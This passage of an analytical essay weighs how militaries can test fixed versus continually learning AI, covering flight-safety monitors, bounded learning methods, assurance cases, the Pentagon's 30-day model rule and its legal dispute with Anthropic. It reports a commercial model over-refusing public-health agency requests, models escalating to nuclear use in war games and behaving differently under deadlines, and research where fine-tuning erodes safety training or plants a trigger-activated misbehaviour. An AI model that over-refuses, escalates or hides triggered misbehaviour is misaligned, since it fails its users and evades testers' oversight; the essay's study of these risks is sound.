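Each limit is a short formula for the margin that remains, such as the current altitude minus the minimum altitude. Singletary and colleagues proved that an aircraft that starts inside the safe region stays there whatever the pilot commands, provided that the aircraft behaves like their mathematical model and the backup manoeuvre works. The proof would still hold if a learned controller replaced the pilot, as long as its commands met some mild technical conditions.

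The model treats the F-16 as a single point and ignores wind and changes in speed. To find out whether such a simple model was good enough, the team flew 14 test scenarios on five flights in September 2024. A human pilot, not an AI agent, tried to break an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a limit of 4 g. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and boundary limits every time. It exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than the model assumed.

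Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, 14 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 19%, with 95% confidence. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the proof, which depends on the model. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the software did nothing to prevent this because nobody had written a limit for it.

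The evidence involving a learned controller comes from simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a related safety program supervised a neural network as it flew a detailed computer model of the X-62A towards another aircraft. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Air Force tested "enhanced safety rules" on the real aircraft in April 2026. The rules are meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits their users set, but the announcement includes no results.

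### Why limits are harder to write for targets

In the same month, AI agents on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Limits on altitude and position can keep an aircraft safe during an intercept, but they can't stop it from intercepting the wrong aircraft.

An altimeter measures altitude directly, independently of the learned model, but no instrument measures whether an object is a mine. If engineers could write a formula that separated mines from boulders in a sonar picture, they wouldn't need a learned model. Altitude also changes gradually, so a monitor can act before the aircraft reaches the limit, but a classifier can change its answer from "mine" to "not a mine" between one picture and the next.

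Recognition also often lacks a safe fallback, whereas an aircraft can usually turn away in level flight. A weapon that cannot identify a contact with confidence can hold its fire, which protects the contact if it is a fishing boat but could be fatal if it is an incoming missile.

Hand-written limits on targets can also fail. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that fit the system's broad criteria for missiles. Narrower criteria would have made that mistake less likely but might have let some real missiles through.

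Limits can still reduce the harm from a wrong identification. Suppose an uncrewed boat may fire only inside a marked area, and only at contacts that its radar has measured at over 25 knots. Most fishing boats are slower than that, so they would be safe even if an update caused the image model to confuse them with attack boats. But an enemy who learned the rule could approach at 20 knots, and the uncrewed boat would not be allowed to fire.

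A navy searching for mines could run the approved fixed model alongside the learning one and inspect every contact that either flags. If the fixed model finds 75% of mines in a rocky strait, the pair will find at least 75% even if the learning model becomes useless, and more if it learns well. However, learning can't remove any of the fixed model's false alarms, and a bad update could add thousands more. The crew would notice the extra alarms quickly, unlike missed mines.

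### Learning in a separate memory

Another way to limit the effect of a bad update is to freeze most of the system. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that keep their weights fixed and store new skills in a separate memory. Most of the researchers work for Skylark Labs, the company that developed the system.

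Suppose an operator shows a robot arm how to pick up a box. The system stores the movement and the positions of key points on the box in a record called a capsule. If the box is later farther away, the system shifts and turns the stored movement to fit. The system saves the adjusted movement as a new capsule when the base model's uncertainty is high, the situation is near the edge of what the capsules cover, and the robot's sensors confirm that the attempt worked. It merges similar capsules and deletes unused ones to keep the memory within a fixed size.

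Singh and colleagues refer to proofs of several properties, each under stated assumptions. For instance, a capsule affects only situations similar to its own, and several capsules together can't change a movement by more than the largest single one could. The proofs don't guarantee that the robot will complete its task.

The researchers measured performance on a robot arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a small drone and an off-road vehicle:

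| What they measured | Before learning in the field | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills, such as grasping | 74.0% | 87.9% |
| Missions made up of several skills | 70.3% | 80.5% |
| Tasks, averaged over the five machines | 65.8% | 68.0% |

The paper's summary gives the gain of 13.9 points for single skills, but the gain for tasks was only about two points on each machine. If a task needed three skills in a row, and their successes were independent, the single-skill improvement would raise the task's success rate from 41% to 68%. Singh and colleagues caution that the three rows measure different things and can't be combined this way. Even so, a navy would care most about whole tasks and missions, and the two rows for those differ on how much learning helped. The paper's table captions also describe the final scores as results on the original test set, but its limitations section states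 that nobody retested the machines on that set.

The evidence on forgetting comes from simulation. After learning in five environments in turn, the system had lost an average of 0.5 points on earlier ones, compared with 11.4 points for a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The researchers did not measure how often the system saves a movement that only seemed to work, but they acknowledge that it could keep reusing such a mistake.

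The design works only if the robot can check its own success. A robot that clamps a charge to a mine can detect whether the clamp has closed, so it might learn safely this way. A sonar vehicle gets no such signal when it misses a mine. Engineers can easily roll back a bad capsule by deleting it, without changing the approved weights. But they would have to test the base model together with its memory, as with a language model and its notes.

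### Learning inside the rounding error

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets all the constrained weights change, but only by tiny amounts. It uses the gaps that rounding leaves when engineers shrink a model for a small computer. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a stored weight of 0.3 stands for anything between 0.25 and 0.35. The method moves the weight within that interval, which the researchers call a cell. A weight moved to 0.33 still rounds to 0.3, so anyone can recover the approved file exactly by rounding again.

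weight in use = stored weight + M × tanh(z)

Training adjusts z. The function tanh always gives a number between −1 and 1, and M is small enough to keep the result inside the interval. Liu and colleagues proved that training therefore can't move a weight outside the interval, whatever the data, if the computer stores numbers precisely enough. In practice, one weight out of 1.4 billion left the interval at the sixth update in each of two demanding runs.

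The researchers tested the method on language models by teaching them new facts. With published models, it stored 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. Each update uses up some of the available room, so the operator eventually has to round the changed weights to new values and issue a new file. In two runs of six updates, with a new file after every second update and replay of older material throughout, the models kept at least 92.8% of what they had learned from each earlier set of facts. However, the amount they learned from a new set fell by roughly half over each run.

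Limiting each weight does not usefully limit the model's behaviour, because small changes add up. In a model with two weights and inputs of 1, moving each weight by 0.05 changes a score by at most 0.1. With 1,000 weights, the same moves can change it by 50. Liu and colleagues saw scores on a test of everyday reasoning fall by 13.7 points over a series of updates. They also took an update that had gone badly wrong and forced every weight back into its interval, but the model remained useless at predicting text.

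For this reason, Liu and colleagues don't claim that tests of the approved model remain valid for the updated one. With their method, people can always return to the approved model and see exactly how far each weight has moved. A navy could get most of that benefit by keeping a second copy of the approved weights on the vehicle, which would take up little space for a small sonar model.

### An assurance case that changes with the model

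An assurance case, which British defence engineers call a safety case when it concerns safety, normally describes one version of a system. Zheng and colleagues propose updating the supporting documents as the model, its training data and its surroundings change. The documents would have version numbers and include evidence collected during use. Each part of the system would have a written contract listing the conditions it needs and what it should deliver when they are met. If the conditions no longer hold, the part should report that its answer is unknown or less reliable, so that other parts don't use it as if it were certain.

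For a mine-hunting vehicle, part of such a case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | The claim lapses if |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stays two metres above the seabed | Proof about the fixed override program | The height sensor fails |
| The model finds 95% of mines on sand | Trials of version 12 | The weights change |
| The seabed here is sand | Shift detector and charts | The detector raises an alarm |

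If the vehicle crosses from sand to rock, the detector raises an alarm and the software withdraws the claim that the seabed is sand. The 95% figure no longer applies, so the software stops the vehicle from marking areas as clear. The vehicle can keep collecting pictures, because the claim about its height doesn't depend on the type of seabed. If the model then updates its weights, the 95% figure no longer applies on sand either until someone has tested the new version.

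This is a proposal, and Zheng and colleagues list certification over a system's whole life among the problems that still need research. Withdrawing claims automatically seems practical if the detector registers the change. Restoring them automatically is harder. A vehicle can collect useful evidence about its height control by recording thousands of hours without touching the bottom, but it collects no such evidence about the mines it misses, so testers would have to try the new version before the software could restore the claim about finding mines.

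## Do general-purpose language models change the choice?

General-purpose language models are hard to classify as fixed or continually learning, because their behaviour can change while their weights stay the same. Suppliers usually fix the weights when they release a version, so most of these models are fixed in the strict sense. But a supplier may release a replacement within months, and users keep changing the instructions, documents and stored notes that the model works from. Test results apply only to the combination of model version, instructions, documents and notes that was tested.

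Suppose a mine-warfare staff has a language model read the contact reports from ten underwater vehicles every night and draft a summary for the ship's captain. Testers check 500 summaries and find them good. A month later, the staff has rewritten the model's instructions, added 200 documents about local fishing gear and connected a tool that plots contacts on a chart. The captain now relies on a system that nobody has tested, even though the model has not been retrained.

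### What a tester would have to freeze

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a copy of Claude on a military system can't change on its own, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. The company can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one completely.

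The parts around the weights are much less stable. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways to get more out of a model without improving the model itself. The first is to let it compute for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens, the word fragments in which these models read and write. The second is to add tools. Google DeepMind connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, which together found a previously unknown software vulnerability. The third is to add something the supplier doesn't have, such as classified data, so the supplier can't test the model with it.

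Goemans and colleagues worry mainly that developers will underestimate what their models can do. A military tester also has to worry about overestimating a system, because a new tool or longer instructions can make it perform worse.

| Part of the system | Who usually changes it | How to keep test results valid |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supplier, at each release | Keep a numbered copy and test each replacement |
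| Standing instructions | Staff or contractor | Number each version and retest after edits |
| Documents it can look up | Staff, often daily | Freeze them, or test with many different sets |
| Notes it writes for itself | The software, during use | Switch them off, or clear them between missions |
| Tools and filters | Contractor or supplier | Freeze their versions and permissions |
| Computing time per answer | Operator or supplier | Fix a limit |

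Even when every part of the system is frozen, it can give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Testers therefore need to collect several answers to each question, but six answers to each of 500 questions don't count as 3,000 independent trials.

Freezing the documents would often defeat their purpose, since the staff wants today's reports in the summary. Testers can instead treat the documents as part of the input. If they test the model on many sets of reports like those it will receive, the results should also hold for tomorrow's set, just as sonar test results apply to images that haven't been taken yet.

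Notes the software writes for itself are harder to deal with because they depend on everything that has happened since the test. Suppose it saves one note a day about the local seabed, and each note has a 1% chance of being wrong. After 60 days, there is a 45% chance that it has saved at least one wrong note (1 − 0.99^60), and that note may affect every later summary. A test on the first day would have found nothing wrong. For a tester, a model with fixed weights and this kind of memory is a learning system, although its operators can at least read and delete the notes.

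### Thirty days for a new version

The US military now wants new versions quickly. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old". He ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the department can deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release". He called this requirement "AI Model Parity" and made it a primary criterion for buying models in future.

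The 30 days begin when the model is released to the public, so all the testing has to fit into that month unless the supplier gives testers a copy earlier. The requirement has no stated exception for weapons, though a language model that selected targets would still be subject to Directive 3000.09. Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, as part of a wider argument for speed. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law.

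Existing procedures are much slower. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer, reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software to run on their networks. The Army also requires a separate assessment for each place the software is used, so approval for an office network doesn't cover a computer in the field. If a supplier released a new version every two months, a version that took six months to approve would be about three releases behind by the time it was approved.

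Much of that time goes on security checks and paperwork, which better procedures could shorten. Measuring reliability also takes time. If the captain's summary must not leave out an important contact more than once in 1,000 reports, testers would need 2,995 correct summaries in a row to show this with 95% confidence. If an analyst takes ten minutes to compare each summary with the original reports, the test would take about 500 hours, or almost the whole 30 days for three analysts. A limit of one in 10,000 would require 30 analysts.

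Testers also can't save time by checking only the cases where the old and new versions disagree, because two versions of a language model will word nearly every summary differently. Someone has to judge whether each difference matters. A second language model can do some of this, but testers then have to find out how often it is wrong.

Courtney proposes matching the checks to the risk. Chatbots and office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours. If one service had already certified a model for intelligence analysis or logistics, another service would give it a 15-day review. Weapons and other safety-critical systems would need a full assurance case under Manual 5000.101. The proposal seems sensible for office tools, where an error does little harm. But the manual excludes generative AI, so testers would have no approved method for assessing a language model in a weapon. Congress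 has ordered a department-wide framework for assessing models, but Courtney notes that it isn't due until June 2027.

Courtney would also send a standard record with every model, covering its training data, its software and the results of simulated attacks. The record has no entry for standing instructions or stored notes, so two ships with identical records could get different summaries from the same reports.

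### Adapting by notes or by new weights

A navy could avoid retraining a fixed language model by putting new examples in its prompt. This can be a poor substitute, since the small model that Fallah and colleagues tested improved greatly when they updated its weights but not when they added examples to its prompt.

They also measured forgetting. They presented 100 scenarios in five groups of 20 and retested the model on all five groups after each one. For every group but the last, they calculated:

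forgetting = best success rate since learning the group − final success rate

The version that learned from examples in its prompt lost an average of 8.9 percentage points, although its weights never changed. The best weight-updating method lost 4.2. Examples from later scenarios probably distracted the model from the earlier ones. Frozen weights therefore don't guarantee stable skills when the context keeps changing.

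Success rates varied widely with the training method. The three weight-updating methods finished at 44%, 49% and 75%, and one of them became unstable when it reused old examples for too long. Larger models may also make better use of examples in a prompt.

### When new training undoes old training

Updating the weights of a language model carries a risk that updating a mine classifier doesn't. Suppliers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and stay within their instructions, and later training can weaken that behaviour. Goemans and colleagues warn that a continually learning model could lose its safety training by accident or because somebody tampered with its data. Their warning rests on argument, but experiments on ordinary retraining support it.

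In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on everyday instructions and answers that contained no harmful content. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to over 30% of forbidden requests, up from about 5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now old, and newer models may be less affected.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The trained model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time to a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer-security class didn't give such answers. Another version gave them only when a particular signal appeared in the prompt.

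A navy might well want to retrain a language model, because safety training can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 a general commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But training a model to answer questions about explosives could easily weaken other refusals the navy wanted to keep. After any such training, regression tests need to cover the model's limits as well as its tasks, including requests to exceed its authority and contacts it should report as uncertain.

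There is little public evidence on how reliable these models are in military work, and much of it comes from games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in open-ended games but escalated much further when it faced a deadline, so a tester could misjudge a model with fixed weights by testing it only without a deadline. The games can't show what a model would do in a real crisis, and they don't measure how often it misreads a sensor or a report.

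### Why Anthropic refused two uses

Anthropic and the Pentagon have fought over who decides whether a language model is reliable enough for a weapon. Until early 2026, the company's terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Hegseth's January memorandum then made "any lawful use" standard language in the Pentagon's AI contracts.

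The company's main reason for its limit on weapons was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. In January he wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant as a challenge to the military's expertise. The court's account of the negotiations gives no failure rate for Claude, so outsiders can't judge how far it fell short. Anthropic also considered the limits essential to its purpose as a company, and it objected to mass surveillance partly because existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible.

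The government's main argument was that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, it was a serious practical objection, because the crew of a ship under attack may have only three minutes to decide. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

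Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to MeriTalk, the designation bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

### Two courts on who can change a model

In the memo behind the designation, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Both arguments depend on the supplier being able to change a model already in use. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic denied this in its brief to the appeals court.

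On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. She found that the government had offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new version themselves before approving it, and the government hadn't explained why those tests would miss drift or hidden biases. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

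Supporters of the designation thought the judge had underestimated a practical problem. Thayer (2026), in the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that operations become uncertain when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over its lawful military uses. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

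The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the designation under the second law, which was passed in 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the person needs no hostile motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

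Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued it had no back door into deployed copies of Claude. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In their view, then, fixed weights don't end a supplier's influence, because a military customer will eventually need the next version.

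This is a stronger argument than the one about remote sabotage. A department that keeps its own copy of an approved model is safe from unwanted changes until it replaces that copy. The more often it replaces the model, the more it depends on what the supplier has done in training, and the 30-day requirement calls for very frequent replacement. Testing each version would catch an ordinary loss of accuracy, but might not catch a fault that appears only in response to a secret signal, like the one in Betley's experiment.

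The same is true of every supplier that trains new versions for the department, so the argument doesn't explain why Anthropic was a greater risk than its competitors. The majority attributed the difference to the contract, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering deliberate subversion through deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, makes a similar criticism and predicts more uncertainty for other contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic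 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

Both sides accept that the department can choose another supplier. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They disagree over whether the department may also label Anthropic a security risk.

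On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Unless it does, the September ruling stands and Claude remains excluded from the department's supply chain.

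## Should armed forces accept less testing to field AI sooner?

Armed forces should sometimes accept less testing. A ship that fights off drones every day may lose more by waiting a month for a fully tested model than by using an imperfect one now. Its crew would also soon notice if the new model were worse, whereas a navy searching for mines might not notice this for half a year. US policy in 2026 favours speed much more generally, and the officials behind it have published little evidence to support this.

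### Five stages and one number

The U.S. Navy set out its case in a seven-page strategy for data and AI. Its announcement of 14 July, *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), quotes Acting Secretary Hung Cao's promise to "out-learn and out-fight any adversary". In the strategy's foreword, Cao wrote that naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies that year, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy*.

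The strategy is built around the "Bits2Effects Cycle", which turns data from the fleet into changes in how the fleet fights. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* lists its five stages. For mine-hunting vehicles they might look like this, with invented times:

| Stage | Example | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Vehicles save pictures of the whole seabed | 1 |
| Transport it | A ship sends the pictures ashore | 3 |
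| Set security markings and access | Officials decide who may see them | 10 |
| Develop | Analysts label contacts and engineers retrain the model | 4 |
| Test and employ | Testers check the new version (3 days) and crews install it (1 day) | 4 |

The results feed into the next round. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the Navy's main measure of progress is "mean time to effect", the average time from capturing new data to a military response. In the example, it is 22 days.

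MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI* describes the stages as a way to find bottlenecks. Dropping all the tests would save three of the 22 days. Software that cut security marking from ten days to one would save nine, and the Navy plans to have such software by the end of March 2027. If the Navy's real delays are anything like these, it can go much faster without testing less.

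Mean time to effect measures how soon something changes, but not whether the change helped. If nine updates in ten raised a model's accuracy by one point and the tenth lowered it by 15, a year of weekly updates would leave the model about 31 points less accurate despite an excellent mean time to effect. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that the service also judges AI projects by cost and operational effectiveness, so it may have the accuracy figures that would reveal such a decline. The Navy would be more convincing if it published those figures alongside the times.

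### Learning by a navy and learning by a model

The strategy's central claim is that organisations "trained merely to field static capabilities" will be at a significant disadvantage against those that continuously learn. This claim is about organisations, so it could be true even of a navy whose models never change their own weights.

Suppose an enemy starts laying mines that look like lobster pots. Within an hour of finding one, the navy can order its crews to inspect every lobster pot, and it can send out a retrained model within a week or so, as Project AMMO did. It can adapt in both ways while its vehicles carry only fixed models. The Decoder reports that lessons from the cycle are supposed to change tactics and training as well as software.

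Navies learned this way long before they had computers. *A Break in the Clouds* (2024), an article on the naval lessons of the war in Ukraine, credits the historian Trent Hone with showing that the US Navy started becoming a learning organisation before 1900. After heavy losses in night battles off Guadalcanal in 1942, it introduced combat information centres, rooms where sailors combined radar and radio reports into one picture for the captain. Much of the improvement came from using existing equipment better.

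A vehicle that updated itself at sea would have the shortest mean time to effect, because it could skip the transport, the security markings and probably the tests. But if it learned about the lobster pots, the other nine vehicles would still ignore them. The Navy's measure could therefore give the best score to the arrangement from which the organisation learns least.

Other advocates make the same comparison as the Navy. SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from a Washington group that promotes American technological strength, predicts that a force able to improve its tactics and equipment overnight will crush one stuck in a procurement cycle of several years. That is probably right, but a navy that tests and releases a fixed model every week is already much closer to the first force than to the second.

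Clark and Patt, of the Hudson Institute, offer better evidence that speed matters. They report that drone designers work in cycles of a month or less and expect a new idea to work perhaps once before the enemy copies or counters it. Russian forces also changed the flight paths of their Iskander missiles to evade Ukraine's Patriot batteries, which then needed slow and expensive upgrades. People made these adaptations, so the examples support faster engineering more than onboard learning.

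### A memorandum that orders speed and testing

The president is also pressing for speed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Donald Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

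Trump's memorandum also requires "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. They must also plan an AI test range. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which a tester could work with. But it gives no rule for telling an unnecessary barrier from a necessary one. A six-month wait for a signature looks unnecessary, while fifteen days of trials to show that a model misses fewer than 1% of mines seem necessary, but an official in a hurry could call those trials unnecessary too.

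The revised directive could settle some of this. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the directive's definitions instead of rewriting them, partly because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

The Navy's strategy goes further than the memorandum, stating that on a "wartime footing", "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Decoder traces the sentence to the Pentagon's wider AI strategy and takes "alignment" to mean how well AI systems do what people intend. The passage is about bureaucratic obstacles, though, so the word may partly mean agreement among offices. It is often sensible to go ahead before every office agrees, but much riskier to do so before a weapon does what its crew intends. To justify that, the Navy would need estimates of the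 risks of both delay and imperfect alignment, and the published accounts of the strategy contain neither.

The strategy pushes decisions about risk to the lowest possible level. A ship's captain knows better than an office in Washington how badly the ship needs an update. But a captain who has seen five updates go well has almost no evidence about a fault that appears in one update out of 50, whereas an office that collects results from the whole fleet might have seen it several times.

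The other step is an "AI War Council", due by the end of 2026, which would authorise in advance wartime changes to the rules on deploying AI. This could work like the change plans that American medical-device makers agree with their regulator. If the council decides in peacetime that ships under attack may use a model after two days of specified tests, crews will get the model quickly and know which tests it has passed. If the council simply agrees to waive tests in wartime, it will save time without having considered which tests are still needed.

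### Where the Navy's delays come from

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined why the Navy is slow to field autonomous systems. Its report *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the public version of a classified report from March 2025, mostly favors faster fielding. GAO warned that the Navy may not meet the fleet's urgent needs unless senior leaders act quickly.

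However, the auditors did not list testing among the main causes of delay. They blamed turnover among leaders and a budget system in which drones compete for money with submarines and aircraft carriers. They also criticised the Navy for fixing every requirement at the start of its two largest programmes for uncrewed vessels. Those programmes then took so long that the results were less relevant when they arrived. The public version of their report leaves out classified details, so testing may have played a smaller part.

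GAO recommended the short, repeated development rounds that leading companies use, in which engineers design, validate and deliver a product and then start again. Each round includes validation, so GAO was recommending more frequent testing. Navy Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the Navy set up an office in December 2025 to bring together 47 separate programmes. GAO listed all three of its recommendations to the Navy as open when it published its report.

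Testing could also be faster. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) found that the people who operate ships don't consistently help plan tests, and that digital copies of a ship could reveal some problems before expensive trials at sea. The House Armed Services Committee proposed regional test hubs and a central register of test sites across the country, including those at universities and private companies. A programme office that waits three months for a free test range could avoid most of that delay without cutting any trials.

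### Fewer people to check the tests

While Congress looked for ways to speed up testing, the Pentagon shrank the office that oversees it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff to 46, about half its previous size. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed weapons deliveries, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

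Cutting the office's budget by two-thirds leaves fewer people outside each programme to object to a weak test plan, though it doesn't reduce trials by the same proportion, because the armed services run most operational tests themselves. Having fewer outside reviewers matters more for AI than for many other systems, because programme managers write their own criteria for when a changed model needs new tests. There seem to be no public figures on how many weeks the smaller office has saved or how many faults it has missed, so neither Hegseth nor his critics can cite a measured effect.

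On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would also make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". The draft would write the Pentagon's existing review of such weapons into law, so that a defence secretary could not drop it by revising the directive. Operators would need a way to supervise and stop a weapon, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records are harder to keep for a weapon that continues to learn.

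These rules have support in both parties. The Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI, so the rules aren't an attempt to stop it.

However, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, its commander would be the main operational test authority for those systems. That might bring users into test planning, where GAO found they were missing. But an officer whose command depends on these systems would also decide whether they work, while the independent test office has fewer staff to challenge that decision.

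None of this is law yet. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but in the Senate only the committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December, appears to be a compromise between the two chambers, since it comes with a joint explanatory statement. Its research and testing part has sections on the test office's deputy directors, regional test hubs, an alternative testing route for some programmes, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. The Senate's rules for autonomous weapons are not among the headings there, though negotiators may have put them elsewhere in the bill.

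### What a single failure can cost

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued for caution in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He warned that a hasty revision of Directive 3000.09 could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that a country where this happened might restrict American bases or flights. That would give an enemy a reason to cause such an incident by fooling a poorly tested weapon. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied that possibility and whether it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

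The letter contains no data, but a 2011 incident supports at least one step of the argument. In November of that year, American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers near the Afghan border. Pakistan closed its roads to NATO supplies for seven months and made the United States leave an airbase. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta put the extra cost of other supply routes at about $100 million a month. People chose those targets, and there is little reason to think Pakistan would have reacted less severely if a machine had chosen them.

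Other failures do less lasting damage to trust. The Navy still used the same type of drone boat a year after the collision off California, which killed nobody and involved only American boats. Trust probably depends less on how often a system fails than on whom it hurts and whether its owners seem to know why it failed.

Crews can also lose trust in a weapon fielded with too little testing. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had barely tested with live warheads, partly because each torpedo cost about $10,000. Many ran about ten feet too deep. Others exploded early or hit a ship without exploding. The Navy took about 21 months to correct the main faults, because fixing one revealed the next and because the bureau responsible for torpedoes often blamed the submarine crews.

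Both sides can cite this case. A few dozen live shots before the war would have exposed the faults, and losing those torpedoes would have mattered far less than the attacks the faults ruined. But the delay after 1941 happened because an organisation was slow to believe its own users, which is the failure the Navy's new strategy is meant to prevent. Submariners eventually proved the faults by firing torpedoes at nets and cliffs, so they got a reliable weapon through more testing.

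### Will China wait?

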